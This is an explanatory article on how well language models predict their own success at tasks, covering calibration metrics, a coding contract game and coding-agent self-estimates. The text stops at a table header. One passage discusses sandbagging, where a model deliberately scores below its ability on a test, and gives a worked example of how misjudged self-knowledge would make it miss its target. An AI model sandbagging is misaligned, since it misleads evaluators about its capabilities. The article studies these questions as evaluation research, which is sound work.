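# Do language models know which tasks they can complete? How well they judge it and how training shifts the judgement

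## What it means for a model to judge whether it can do a task

A language model is a program that produces text one small piece, or token, at a time. Language models now write software, solve mathematics problems and operate other programs. Before a model starts a task, a user can ask it whether it will succeed. The model's answer, given as a probability or as yes or no, is its self-assessed feasibility.

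Suppose a user asks a model for a Python function that merges two customer lists and drops the duplicates. The model may agree and then produce a function that does not work, in which case the user loses time finding the fault, or loses more if nobody finds it. Or the model may decline although it would have produced a working function, and the user does the job by hand unnecessarily. Declining a feasible task is called false abstention. A model is optimistic if it says yes more often than its success warrants, and conservative if it says yes less often.

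Most tested models are biased towards saying they can complete a task. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) found that every Llama, GPT and Claude model tested overestimated its success rate on a set of Python tasks. A developer can easily remove this bias by making the model answer "no" more often, but the model may still refuse the wrong tasks. Much of the field's vocabulary distinguishes this overall bias from the ability to tell which tasks the model can complete.

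### Impossible tasks and out-of-reach tasks

The customer-list request can be infeasible because the user forgot to attach one of the lists. The task is then impossible, because nobody could complete it with what is there. Suppose instead that both lists are present but full of misspelt names in several alphabets, and the model merges them correctly in one attempt out of ten. The task is then out of reach for this model, though a stronger model or a patient person would manage it.

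A task that needs a missing file is impossible for every model, and a model can notice the problem by reading the request carefully. Whether a task is beyond a model's abilities depends on which model the user asks, and the answer may change when the developer trains that model further. A high score for recognizing impossible tasks is therefore weak evidence that a model can gauge its own abilities.

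There is some evidence that skill at judging whether an answer is correct carries over to recognizing tasks that can't be done. In *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know*, Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues (2024) trained models to estimate whether their answers to ordinary questions were correct, then tested them on a dataset that includes unanswerable questions. The trained models gave the unanswerable questions lower confidence than untrained models did under a simple prompt. But this result comes from a single dataset, and a question with no known answer is quite different from a task that can't be done because a file is missing.

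### Before the attempt and after it

A model can also estimate its chance of success either before or after it answers. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) distinguished these two estimates in the Anthropic study *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, and later work has mostly kept the distinction. For P(True), the model writes an answer, then rereads the question with that answer and estimates the probability that the answer is correct. For P(IK), short for "probability that I know", the model sees only the question and estimates the probability that it will answer correctly. A user deciding whether to give a model a task needs something like P(IK).

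To train it, the researchers sampled 30 answers to each of many trivia questions. If 20 were right and 10 wrong, the training data contained 20 copies of the question labelled "I know" and 10 labelled "I don't know". They then fine-tuned the whole model, together with a small added output unit, to predict the label. The resulting estimates depended on the contents of the prompt as well as the topic. When asked which state's rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013, the largest model (52 billion parameters) estimated an 18% chance that it knew the answer. The estimate rose to 78% when the prompt included a Wikipedia article on the Idaho hall of fame above the question.

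P(IK) may have measured how hard a question is for any model, rather than what a particular model knows. Kadavath and colleagues compared two models of equal size with different training data, A and B, on the trivia questions that only one of them answered correctly. Model A's average P(IK) was 0.463 on the questions that only A got right and 0.408 on those that only B got right. Model B's average was 0.477 on the questions that only B got right and 0.409 on the others. These gaps of about six points are real but small, which suggests that the estimates mostly reflected how hard the questions were for both models.

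Kapoor and colleagues studied estimates made after an answer exists. They fine-tuned open models on up to about 20,000 graded answers and found that roughly 1,000 were enough to beat methods that rely on prompting. But a trained Mistral 7B predicted the correctness of LLaMA-2 7B's answers better than LLaMA-2 7B did. In another run, they kept the correctness labels but replaced the answers in the training data with wrong ones, so the model could learn only which questions tend to get wrong answers. This estimator did about as well as a small classifier trained on the model's frozen internal features, and clearly worse than an estimator trained on the real answers. So a fair part of the signal comes from the question alone, and the answer adds more, which an estimate made before the attempt can't use.

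A model that reasons at length before estimating whether it can do a task may solve the task first and report afterwards. To prevent this, *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* switched reasoning off for its single-step tasks. *LLMs Can Predict Failure Risk* (2026) used a prompt that forbids solving the problem and capped the reply at 256 tokens. The cap is probably the firmer safeguard, since a model can ignore an instruction. A test in *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) instead shows the model the correct answer and asks how likely its own answer would be to match. This isolates the model's ability to predict its own behaviour, but the test can't be used when the correct answer is not yet known.

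### Success as a rate

A language model normally picks its tokens partly at random, so the same request can produce a working function on one attempt and a broken one on the next. Its ability to do a task is therefore a success rate rather than a yes or no. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) calls this rate the expected accuracy, μ, and defines it as the share of responses that would be correct if the model were sampled on the same task infinitely many times.

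Researchers can only estimate μ from a limited number of attempts. With k attempts, the variance of the estimate is μ(1 − μ)/k. For a task that the model completes half the time, the standard error is 0.5 after one attempt, 0.22 after five and 0.05 after a hundred. The number of attempts varies widely between studies. Yang and colleagues sample 100 responses per question, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) sample 30, *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) uses 20, and the main experiments in *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) use five. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* also uses the name P(IK) for the measured share of correct answers, whereas Kadavath and colleagues used it for the model's prediction of that share.

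The expected accuracy gives two possible targets for a stated probability s. Response calibration compares s with c, the correctness of one particular response (1 or 0). Capability calibration compares s with μ. If the loss is the squared difference, averaged over tasks, Yang and colleagues prove that

capability loss = expected response loss − average variance of correctness,

where the variance for each task is μ(1 − μ). Suppose a model completes a task 70% of the time and states 0.7. The capability loss is zero. The response loss is (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 when the attempt succeeds and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 when it fails, which averages 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. That is exactly the variance, 0.7 × 0.3. A perfect estimate thus looks faulty against single attempts. If the model states 0.9 instead, the capability loss is 0.04 and the expected response loss 0.25, and the difference is again 0.21.

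Because the variance does not depend on s, both losses rank competing estimators the same way on average, but a single draw of one attempt per task can favour a different estimator. In simulations, Yang and colleagues found that this could happen for six of 21 pairs of model and dataset. For OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b on a set of competition mathematics problems, it happened in 12.3% of draws. One attempt per task is therefore often enough for comparing methods over a large dataset.

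The correctness of a single response is a much worse label for individual tasks. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, which is 1 − (1 − μ)^k, where μ is the chance that one attempt succeeds. If a task with μ = 0.5 fails once, it gets the label 0, which implies that the model will fail however often it tries, although at least one of four attempts would succeed about 94% of the time. Yang and colleagues measured this error by forecasting pass@k for the model Qwen3-8B on the 500 problems of MATH-500. Forecasts based on the correctness of one response had a mean squared error of 0.054 at k = 1, 0.088 at k = 4, 0.125 at k = 16 and 0.154 at k = 64. A simple classifier trained to predict expected accuracy from the model's internal activations before it answered had an error of 0.013 at k = 64.

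A model can have high expected accuracy on a task it doesn't understand. Kadavath and colleagues give an example they credit to Owain Evans, "Name a composite integer in the range [1,100]". A model that picks numbers from that range at random scores about 75% without knowing what a composite integer is. Calling a task feasible also requires a cut-off on μ. Kadavath and colleagues used 0.5 for most tasks but sometimes 0.25 for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, because their model solved so few of those more than half the time. The measured share of feasible tasks that a model recognises depends on the cut-off chosen.

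### Scoring stated probabilities

A model's stated probabilities are well calibrated when they match its success rates. For example, it should succeed at about 70% of the tasks to which it gives a 70% chance. Researchers usually summarize calibration with the expected calibration error (ECE), for which zero is a perfect score. They sort the estimates into bins, often ten, take the absolute gap between the average stated probability and the success rate in each bin, and average the gaps.

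Discrimination is how well a model's stated probabilities separate the tasks it completes from the tasks it fails. It is usually measured by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which equals the chance that a randomly chosen task the model completes had a higher stated probability than a randomly chosen task it fails. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ordering gives 1. AUROC depends only on the order of the probabilities, so halving all of them doesn't change it but may make the calibration much worse.

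The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 for success and 0 for failure. Lower is better. The score reflects both calibration and discrimination. It is also a proper scoring rule, which means that a model gets the best expected score by stating the true probability.

These measures can give very different results for the same model. Suppose a model assigns a 60% chance of success to each of 100 tasks and completes 60 of them. Its ECE is zero, but its AUROC is 0.5 because it rates every task the same. Its Brier score is 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24, barely better than the 0.25 it would get by assigning 50% to every task.

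Real models can also rank questions well by how likely they are to answer them correctly, yet give inaccurate probabilities. When Kadavath and colleagues trained P(IK) on trivia alone and tested it on arithmetic, the AUROC was already 0.928, but the Brier score was a mediocre 0.194. Adding arithmetic and other tasks to the training data improved the AUROC to 0.987 and the Brier score to 0.042. On LAMBADA, a story-completion test, the version trained only on trivia gave low probabilities to nearly everything and also ranked the questions poorly, with an AUROC of 0.606 and a Brier score of 0.431. The broader training improved these to 0.853 and 0.108.

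A model's Brier score can improve with almost no gain in discrimination. Yang and colleagues asked gpt-oss-20b whether it could answer questions from SimpleQA, a hard factual quiz on which its expected accuracy was only 3.9%, and used the probability of "Yes" as its estimate. The loss against expected accuracy was 0.600. They then applied isotonic regression, which uses training questions to fit a curve that turns each stated probability into a more realistic one and never reverses the order of two tasks. The loss fell to 0.024, but the rank correlation between estimate and expected accuracy, which replaces AUROC when the target is a rate, rose only from 0.09 to 0.11. The estimates were no longer far too high, but they still barely indicated which questions the model would get right. Kapoor and colleagues report a milder effect from training, where a penalty that kept the fine-tuned model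 close to the original cut ECE from 29.9% to 10.8% but raised AUROC only from 70.2% to 71.6%.

### Scoring yes-or-no decisions

In many experiments, the model says whether it can do a task without giving a probability. Feasible recall is the share of feasible tasks that the model says it can do, and infeasible recall is the share of infeasible tasks that it says it cannot do. Accuracy is the share of all tasks that it judges correctly.

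Macro F1 is the unweighted average of the F1 for "yes" verdicts and the F1 for "no" verdicts, so the rarer kind of task counts as much as the common kind. Each F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2PR/(P + R), where precision is the share of verdicts of that kind that are right.

Suppose we ask models whether they can do each of 100 tasks, 60 feasible and 40 infeasible. An optimistic model answers yes for 58 of the feasible tasks and 32 of the infeasible ones. A conservative model answers yes for 40 feasible tasks and 5 infeasible ones. The table also includes a model that always answers yes, and a version of the optimistic model with half of its yes answers, chosen at random, changed to no.

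| Model | Yes to feasible (of 60) | Yes to infeasible (of 40) | Feasible recall | Infeasible recall | Accuracy | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always yes | 60 | 40 | 100% | 0% | 60% | 0.38 |
| Optimistic | 58 | 32 | 97% | 20% | 66% | 0.55 |
| Conservative | 40 | 5 | 67% | 88% | 75% | 0.75 |
| Optimistic, half its yeses reversed at random | 29 | 16 | 48% | 60% | 53% | 0.53 |

The optimistic model's accuracy is 66%, but answering yes to every task without reading it would give 60%. The weakness is clearer in macro F1, which averages the F1 scores for the yes and no answers. The model answers yes 90 times and is right 58 times, which with a recall of 97% gives an F1 of 0.77. It answers no 10 times and is right 8 times, but this identifies only 8 of the 40 infeasible tasks, so the F1 is 0.32. The macro F1 is therefore 0.55.

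Random reversal raises infeasible recall from 20% to 60%, even though the model has learned nothing. A study that reported only infeasible recall would record this as a large success and miss that feasible recall halves. The randomly altered model answers yes to 45 tasks, as many as the conservative model, but 29 of its yeses are correct, compared with 40 of the conservative model's. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* similarly notes that how often a model chooses to solve a task can match how often it succeeds, even when it picks the wrong tasks.

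The conservative model discriminates better, but it wrongly abstains from 20 of the 60 tasks it could have done. Accuracy and macro F1 don't account for how serious each kind of error is. If a failed attempt is easy to detect and harmless, a user may well prefer the optimistic model, which completes 58 tasks, compared with the conservative model's 40.

### How developers train a model's answers

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is further training of a model to reproduce given example outputs. *Reshaping Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) describes how the model learns to produce each token of an example from the tokens before it. To change how a model judges whether it can do a task, a developer writes or collects examples whose desired answer is "I can do this", "I cannot" or a number. The choice of examples and labels determines what the model learns to say.

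In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model attempts a task, a program checks the result, for instance by running unit tests or comparing a number with the known solution, and training makes outputs with a high reward more likely. *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on training open models, introduced the name. Its objective is the checker's reward minus a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (2025) describes a common form in which every token of a response gets the same reward, +1 if the answer is correct and −1 if it is wrong. An opening "I can do this" therefore gets +1 when the answer that follows is correct. A checker that looks only at the final answer also gives an honest refusal the same reward as a failed attempt.

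Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) uses such rewards to update the model, and most current RLVR systems use it, according to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for Large Model* (2025). The model attempts the same task several times, and the algorithm compares each attempt's reward with the group's average. If two of eight attempts succeed, with rewards of 1 for success and 0 for failure, the average is 0.25. The update makes the successful attempts, which are 0.75 above the average, more likely and the failed ones, which are 0.25 below it, less likely. (The standard version also divides these differences by the spread of the rewards.) When all eight attempts fail, as they will on an impossible task under a checker of this kind, every reward equals the average, so the comparison doesn't change the model.

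## Coding models predict their own success and bet on it

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (ICLR 2026), Casey Barkan, Sid Black and Oliver Sourbut measured how well existing models judge their own chances of success at coding, without training them further to do so. In the first experiment, models state their probability of success on short tasks. In the second, they bet imaginary money on such tasks, and in the third, they revise their estimates while working through longer ones. The models come from the Llama, GPT and Claude families, and the newest are GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

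### Estimates before writing any code

The first experiment uses BigCodeBench, a collection of 1,140 Python tasks that each ask for one function. The researchers showed a model a task, told it not to solve the task yet, and asked for the percentage chance that a single attempt would be correct. They also warned the model that it might have to solve the problem later and that a failure would then have very serious consequences. They hoped this warning would encourage careful estimates without explicitly telling the model to avoid overconfidence. They then gave the model the same task in a separate prompt and tested the function it wrote.

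Despite the warning, every model overestimated its success rate. Most could still tell the tasks apart to some degree, with an AUROC above 0.5.

To see whether more capable models judge themselves better, the researchers ranked the models in each family by their average score on four tests of coding, science and general knowledge. Neither overestimation nor AUROC showed a trend among the Llama and GPT models. Each more capable Claude model overestimated itself less than the one before, and AUROC also seemed to rise. But it started low, and most Claude models had a lower AUROC than several Llama and GPT models.

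A fall in overestimation is weak evidence that a model has become better at predicting its own success. If a model and its successor both give every task a 90% chance of success, but the first solves 40% of the tasks and the second solves 60%, overestimation falls from 50 points to 30. Yet neither model's predictions distinguish the tasks it solves from the ones it fails. For the Claude models, the rise in AUROC is better evidence, but it comes from only a handful of them.

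Barkan, Black and Sourbut set the reasoning budget to zero for GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4 and the Sonnet models from 3.7 to 4.5, to stop these reasoning models from solving the short tasks before giving an estimate. The results therefore describe the models with much of their ability disabled. A model might forecast better if it could reason briefly about what a task requires without writing the code. Barkan and colleagues call the exclusion of reasoning a significant limitation of their first two experiments.

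The authors also discuss how overestimation affects sandbagging, in which a model deliberately scores below its ability on a test. To hit a chosen score, the model has to know which questions it can answer. Suppose it can solve 50 of 100 questions, believes it can solve 80 (including those 50), and wants a score of 40. If it honestly attempts 40 of the 80, picked at random, and gets the rest wrong on purpose, it will score about 25. The authors think current models would undershoot by enough for evaluators to notice, though their experiments didn't include sandbagging.

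### Nine contracts at a dollar each

In the second experiment, a model plays a software contractor and receives nine offers in a row, each for one BigCodeBench task. For each offer, the model states how likely it thinks it is to succeed, then accepts or declines. If it accepts, it has to write the code, and it earns $1 if the code passes every test or loses $1 if it fails any. If it declines, it neither gains nor loses money. Earlier offers, decisions, code and results stay in the conversation, so the model can learn from them.

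The researchers wanted each model to be able to solve exactly half of the tasks. They found 271 tasks that every model in their original line-up had solved and 193 that every model had failed. They then listed all 512 possible sequences of nine solvable or unsolvable tasks and filled each position with a random task of the matching type. Any run of earlier tasks is therefore followed by a solvable task as often as an unsolvable one, so a model can't use the order of earlier successes and failures to predict the next result. GPT-5.1 and Sonnet 4.5 came out after the researchers built the set, so they replaced the tasks that didn't match the required type for these two models.

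A perfect predictor would accept the solvable half and decline the rest. It would earn an average of $0.50 per contract, or $4.50 over all nine. Accepting everything earns nothing on average, and so does declining everything. In general,

expected profit per contract = ½ × (share of solvable tasks accepted − share of unsolvable tasks accepted).

A model that accepts half of the contracts at random accepts half of the solvable tasks and half of the unsolvable ones, so it also earns nothing. In this game, declining contracts only helps if the model declines unsolvable tasks more often than solvable ones.

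By the fifth offer, Claude Sonnet 3.5 had cut back to accepting about half of the contracts, and its profit rose. GPT-4.1 barely changed its acceptance rate or its estimates, and its profit stayed near zero. Yet AUROC did not improve for Sonnet 3.5 during the game, while it improved slightly for GPT-4.1. Profits also rose greatly for the other Sonnet models and GPT-4.5, with only slight gains in AUROC. More capable models tended to learn more from their results, although Opus 4 did worse than every Sonnet model. AUROC fell for several smaller models. All of the models remained optimistic, still predicting success more than half of the time at the ninth contract.

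A model can earn more without ranking tasks any better if it previously accepted nearly everything and so made no use of its ranking. Suppose 50 of 100 contracts are solvable. A model gives a 95% chance of success to 50 contracts, of which 35 are solvable, and a 75% chance to the other 50, of which 15 are solvable. Its AUROC is 0.70. If it accepts every contract it rates above 70%, it accepts all 100 and earns nothing.

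Suppose that a few failures lead the model to lower every estimate by ten points. Its AUROC is still 0.70, and its average estimate of 75% is still far above the true 50%. But its estimates for the weaker group are now below the 70% threshold, so it accepts only 50 contracts. It succeeds at 35 and fails at 15, earning $20, or $0.20 per contract offered. The Sonnet models seem to have gained similarly. They became more cautious without becoming better judges, and this caution raised their earnings because their estimates already ranked the tasks better than chance.

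The contract game is also an easy test of self-knowledge, because it uses only tasks that all models solved or all models failed and leaves out the 676 on which the models differed. A model can do well with just a general sense of which tasks are hard. Kadavath and colleagues found that estimates of this kind mostly reflect how hard a question is for any model, and the game can't show whether a model knows anything more specific about itself.

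Some of the caution may also come from the prompt, which included an instruction to treat failure on an accepted contract as a sign of overconfidence and be more judicious. Sonnet 3.5 had this instruction from the start but accepted fewer contracts only as results came in, so its failures evidently influenced its decisions. But a model without the instruction might have learned less from them.

### Consistent decisions from inflated estimates

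To check whether a model's stated probabilities were related to what it then did, Barkan, Black and Sourbut grouped the offers by the model's profit so far, because a rational agent may become more or less careful as it wins or loses. In each group, they looked for the threshold that best separated accepted offers from declined ones. For every model, nearly all decisions fitted such a threshold.

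The thresholds also indicate how a model treats risk. When its estimate equals the threshold p, a rational agent is indifferent between accepting and declining, so

p · u(w + 1) + (1 − p) · u(w − 1) = u(w),

where w is the profit so far and u(w) is how much the agent values having that profit. The researchers set u(0) = 0 and u(1) = 1 and worked out the other values step by step. For example, a threshold of 70% at w = 0 gives 0.7 + 0.3 · u(−1) = 0, so u(−1) is about −2.33. Such a model treats losing a dollar as more than twice as bad as winning a dollar is good. An agent indifferent to risk would accept anything above 50%, the break-even point when a win and a loss are equally large. All the tested models were averse to risk at every level of profit.

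The authors conclude that the models make approximately rational decisions given their estimates, but earn too little because those estimates are too high. The evidence that the decisions are rational is somewhat weaker than it looks. The authors point out that u always rises with profit, as it should for a rational agent, but their equation gives a rising u for any threshold between 0 and 1, so this adds nothing to the threshold test. A model that accepts almost every contract also automatically fits a very low threshold, so the test is most informative for models such as Sonnet 3.5, which accepted about half. Even for these models, the reply format puts the estimate just before the yes-or-no decision, and they might follow their estimates less closely if they never had to state them.

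If the conclusion is right, a developer should work on the estimates rather than on how the model uses them. But correcting only the estimates could make a risk-averse model too conservative. In the example above, calibrated estimates would be 70% for the better group and 30% for the other. A model with a threshold of 75% would then decline all 100 contracts and earn nothing. With its estimates inflated to 95% and 70%, it would accept the better group and earn $20.

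The paper's explanation for the higher profits changed between versions. The abstract of an earlier version, *Do LLMs Know What They Are Capable Of?*, credited the gains of the Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 to increasing risk aversion. The later version says that a modest drop in the models' estimates was enough, because they were already averse to risk. In both explanations, the models accept fewer contracts without necessarily getting better at telling which tasks they can complete.

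### Revising the estimate during longer tasks

The third experiment used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks in which a model has to fix a reported fault in existing code. A technical problem reduced the set to 499. The model worked as an agent, running commands, reading the output and deciding what to do next, with up to 70 such tool calls per task. After each call, it estimated its chance of eventually succeeding, and it gave a final estimate after submitting its work. The researchers told the model in the prompt that they were judging the accuracy of these estimates, not its success at the task.

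The researchers could leave reasoning on because no model could finish such a task in its hidden reasoning alone. They tested five OpenAI and five Claude configurations, and four of the ten used reasoning: o1, GPT-5.1, Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4.5.

Most models' estimates didn't improve as the models became familiar with the task, although the researchers had expected them to. All the Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o, the weakest model in the experiment, became substantially less so. The final estimate separated successes from failures significantly better than the first in only four of the ten configurations (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o1 and GPT-5.1 without reasoning). The configurations with reasoning did no better than the others, and some did worse, in both overconfidence and AUROC.

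The Sonnet models' AUROC rose in the early steps and later fell below its starting value. Their estimates climbed quickly on tasks they went on to solve and slowly on tasks they went on to fail, so the gap between the two groups was widest early on and shrank as confidence in the failing attempts caught up. Several Sonnet models ranked the tasks much better again when they looked back at their submitted work. An estimate from the early steps is therefore more useful for deciding which of Sonnet's attempts to abandon than one from just before submission.

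Agents' confidence can also fall as they work. In *Last Step Matters* (2026), a study of agents on long tasks, average confidence fell from 77% at the halfway point to 65% at the end, still well above the 31% of attempts that succeeded.

### Forecasting success in mathematics

Coding models' optimism need not extend to other subjects. *LLMs Can Predict Failure Risk* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) includes a test in which gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, estimates whether it will solve a competition mathematics problem in one attempt. The researchers obtained usable estimates for 329 of 423 problems. The AUROC was 0.859, and the estimates were also close to the actual success rates:

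| Stated chance of success | Problems | Solved in one attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 0–20% | 29 | 14% |
| 20–40% | 104 | 22% |
| 40–60% | 70 | 49% |
| 60–80% | 52 | 75% |
| 80–100% | 74 | 97% |

Over all 329 problems, the model's average estimate was about 53%, and it solved 52%. But it was somewhat too optimistic about hard problems. The benchmark sorts its problems into ten tiers of difficulty, and on tiers 6 to 8 the model predicted about 36% and solved 21%. On the five easiest tiers, it predicted 63% and solved 67%.

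The 94 problems without an estimate don't seem to include a large number of failures. The model solved about 70% of them, a higher share than among the problems with an estimate. In 72 cases the reply reached its length limit before the model gave a number, and in the other 22 the request itself failed.

These results are much better than the coding results, but the two studies differ in too many ways to say why. Yang, Jiang and colleagues capped each reply at 256 tokens, which may still leave room to work out an easy problem, so some of the estimates near 100% could have come after the problem was already solved. Another possible reason is that competition problems are easier to judge by their appearance than Python tasks.

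Difficulty explains much of the result. Ranking the same problems by difficulty tier alone gives an AUROC of 0.773, about nine points below the model's own estimates. The researchers also asked Llama-3.1-70B and Gemma-3-27B whether gpt-oss-120b would solve each problem, and their AUROCs were 0.743 and 0.768, about the same as ranking by tier. Gpt-oss-120b may therefore have some knowledge specific to itself, or it may just be better than these older models at judging mathematics. The researchers didn't compare it with an outside model of equal strength. When Gemma-3-27B estimated its own success on a different selection of the problems, its AUROC was 0.787, compared with 0.765 for ranking by tier.

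Good judgement in one subject also doesn't guarantee it in another. In the same study, gpt-oss-120b rated its answers to biology questions after giving them, which should be easier than forecasting. Under one of the two prompt conditions, the AUROC was only 0.58. The model gave its answers an average chance of about 48% of being right, but only 18% were.

Yang, Jiang and colleagues then used the mathematics estimates to guide decisions, much as in the contract game. If gpt-oss-120b estimated its chance of success at 70% or more, it answered directly. If the estimate was lower or missing, it used a slower procedure that included checking and correcting its work. This policy solved 78.0% of the problems at an average of 45,000 tokens each. Asking the model directly which procedure to use solved 73.8% at 71,300 tokens. But using the slower procedure on every problem solved 78.5% at 47,600 tokens,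 so the estimates saved only about 5% of the tokens. An estimate that discriminates well can still be of little practical use if a simple fixed policy does nearly as well.

### Evidence from newer models

No one appears to have published a repeat of the BigCodeBench estimates or the contract game on models from mid or late 2026, so it is unknown whether the Claude trend continued on these tests or whether the newest models would bet more profitably. Several 2026 studies address related questions, and most still find that models overestimate themselves.

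In *Blind Spots* (2026), models estimated their chance of completing a command-line task before taking any action. All of them were overconfident on both of the study's benchmarks. The gap between predicted and actual success was smallest for GLM-5.2, at 13 and 15 points, and largest for the small model Qwen3.5-9B, at 38 and 41. Every model's estimates were lower on the harder benchmark, but they fell by less than its success rate did.

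*Agentic Self-Awareness* (2026), which tested GPT-5.5 and GPT-4o on similar command-line tasks, reports AUROCs of 0.890 and 0.880 for feasibility estimates under two configurations. These results suggest that some agents, before they begin, can rank such tasks well by feasibility. The two figures come from slightly different sets of cases, so they don't establish that one configuration is better.

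The largest overestimate comes from research mathematics. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose open problems in geometric analysis that it thought it had at least a 50% chance of settling. Its average estimate was 61.7%, but it settled only 10.3% of the problems. Its Brier score was 0.351, whereas stating 10.3% for every problem would have scored about 0.09. It did tend to give higher estimates to the problems it settled. Part of the gap may come from selection, because choosing only problems with high estimates favours those whose difficulty the model has underestimated, even if its errors average zero across all open problems. The attempts also had no fixed budget, so the 10.3% isn't the success rate of a standard attempt.

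Claude Opus 5 is the one clear exception to the optimism, though it made its predictions after doing the work rather than before. In *AgentTime* (2026), agents wrote programs and then predicted their scores on tests they hadn't seen. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 overestimated their scores by 20 percentage points on average, and GPT-5.6 Sol also overestimated its scores. Claude Opus 5 usually underestimated its scores, typically by more than 10 points. It predicted 86% for two runs that earned 99.5% and 96.7%.

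## Software agents estimate success before, during and after the work

Finished work should be easier to judge than a task not yet started, because there is something to inspect. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues tested this on coding agents in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026). They drew 100 random tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a collection of programming tasks in existing software projects that require changing an average of 107 lines across four files. GPT-5.2-Codex completed 35% of the tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 27% and Gemini 3 Pro 22%.

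### What each estimating agent can see

In this study, the agent that gives the estimate is not the agent that does the work. Both run on the same model, but the estimating agent has its own prompt and its own information. It can read files, search the code and look through the project's history. It can't change files or run code, so it can't simply test whether a solution works. The researchers compared four conditions:

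- Before the work, the agent sees the task description and the original code.
- During the work, it sees the record of the run up to 25%, 50% or 75% of the steps. Its prompt asks whether the approach is sound, whether the working agent has found the root cause and whether there are signs of confusion.
- After the work, it sees the task description, the finished patch (the set of changes to the code) and the project with the patch applied.
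- In the bug-finding condition, it sees the same material as after the work, but it has to search for flaws before it gives an estimate.

### Estimates against actual success

The models overestimated their success in nearly every condition. The table shows average estimates.

| Model | Before | At 25% | At 50% | At 75% | Finished patch | Finished patch, bug-finding | Actual success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
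| GPT-5.2-Codex | 70% | 67% | 63% | 47% | 73% | 61% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99% | 87% | 80% | 67% | 77% | 62% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 64% | 58% | 37% | 17% | 61% | 47% | 27% |

Gemini's estimates before the work averaged 99%, which leaves almost no room to rate one task as harder than another. GPT's estimates for finished patches had a Brier score of 0.40, worse than the 0.35 × 0.65 = 0.23 it would have scored by stating 35% for every task. Both before and after the work, all three models did worse than if they had always stated their average success rate, although that rate has to be measured first.

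Seeing the patch didn't measurably help the models tell successes from failures either. The next table gives the AUROCs with Kaddour and colleagues' 95% confidence intervals.

| Model | Before | Finished patch | Finished patch, bug-finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 0.62 (0.50–0.75) | 0.58 (0.46–0.70) | 0.55 (0.42–0.68) |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.57 (0.43–0.70) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.64 (0.49–0.78) | 0.55 (0.42–0.67) | 0.64 (0.51–0.76) |

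The intervals are wide because each model completed only 22 to 35 tasks, and only one interval lies entirely above 0.5. All three models ranked the tasks slightly better before the work than after it, but no difference is statistically significant. If the two kinds of estimate were equally good, the earlier one would still do better for all three models about one time in eight by chance, and more often if the same tasks mislead them all. These results therefore only suggest that a patch makes judgement worse.

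The researchers also combined the estimates from before and after the work. Taking the higher of the two gave the best AUROC of any method for GPT (0.68) and Claude (0.65), but also the worst overestimates, at 44 and 46 points. Taking the lower reduced the overestimates to 29 and 26 points but gave AUROCs of 0.57 and 0.54, so the better-calibrated method was worse at ranking tasks.

### Why a finished patch may mislead

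One task asked for a new dark-mode setting in the web browser qutebrowser. Before the work, the estimating agent gave a 45% chance of success. The main risk it identified was that the working agent needed the exact internal name that Chromium, the underlying browser engine, uses for the setting, and couldn't look it up. After the work, the estimate rose to 82%. The patch added the new value, handled the right software version and seemed logically sound, but it failed.

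Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a patch draws the agent's attention to whether the code looks plausible, while an agent without a patch has to consider what makes the task difficult. Also, the same model writes and reviews the code, so a wrong guess that seemed reasonable to the agent that wrote the code may well seem reasonable to the one reviewing it. But this is one example, chosen to illustrate the idea, and the study didn't test the explanation directly.

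The optimism doesn't seem to come from models favouring their own work. In a smaller test with 25 tasks, GPT rated its own patches at 74% on average and Gemini's at 51%, which the researchers describe as self-preference. But Gemini also rated GPT's patches higher than its own, at 91% compared with 72%, and GPT did complete more tasks in the main experiment.

### Does looking for bugs improve the ranking?

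The bug-finding prompt can produce a much better review. One task for Open Library, an online book catalogue, required search results to include an additional identifier, and the proposed patch failed. The ordinary reviewer had found the one-line addition plausible and given it an 85% chance of success. The bug-finding reviewer followed the code further, found that a later function would still leave the identifier out, and gave the patch a 25% chance.

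On average, the prompt lowered the estimates by 12 to 15 points. This reduced the expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT, from 0.66 to 0.53 for Gemini and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude. The longer review cost $0.52 per task instead of $0.23.

The reviewers could become better calibrated without finding more of the faulty patches. Suppose a reviewer estimates an average chance of success of 80% for working patches and 75% for faulty ones. If a new prompt lowers every estimate by 15 points, the averages become 65% and 60%. Calibration improves if most patches fail, but the gap is still five points. If the prompt instead lowers the estimates for working patches by 5 points and for faulty ones by 20, the averages become 75% and 55%, and the gap widens to 20 points, so the estimates separate the two groups better.

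The researchers tested whether the bug-finding prompt lowered all estimates equally or better separated working patches from faulty ones. For each patch, they subtracted the bug-finding estimate from the ordinary estimate, then averaged these drops separately for working and faulty patches. The p-value is the chance of seeing a difference between the two averages at least this large if the prompt lowered both groups equally.

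| Model | Drop on working patches | Drop on faulty patches | p-value | Change in AUROC |
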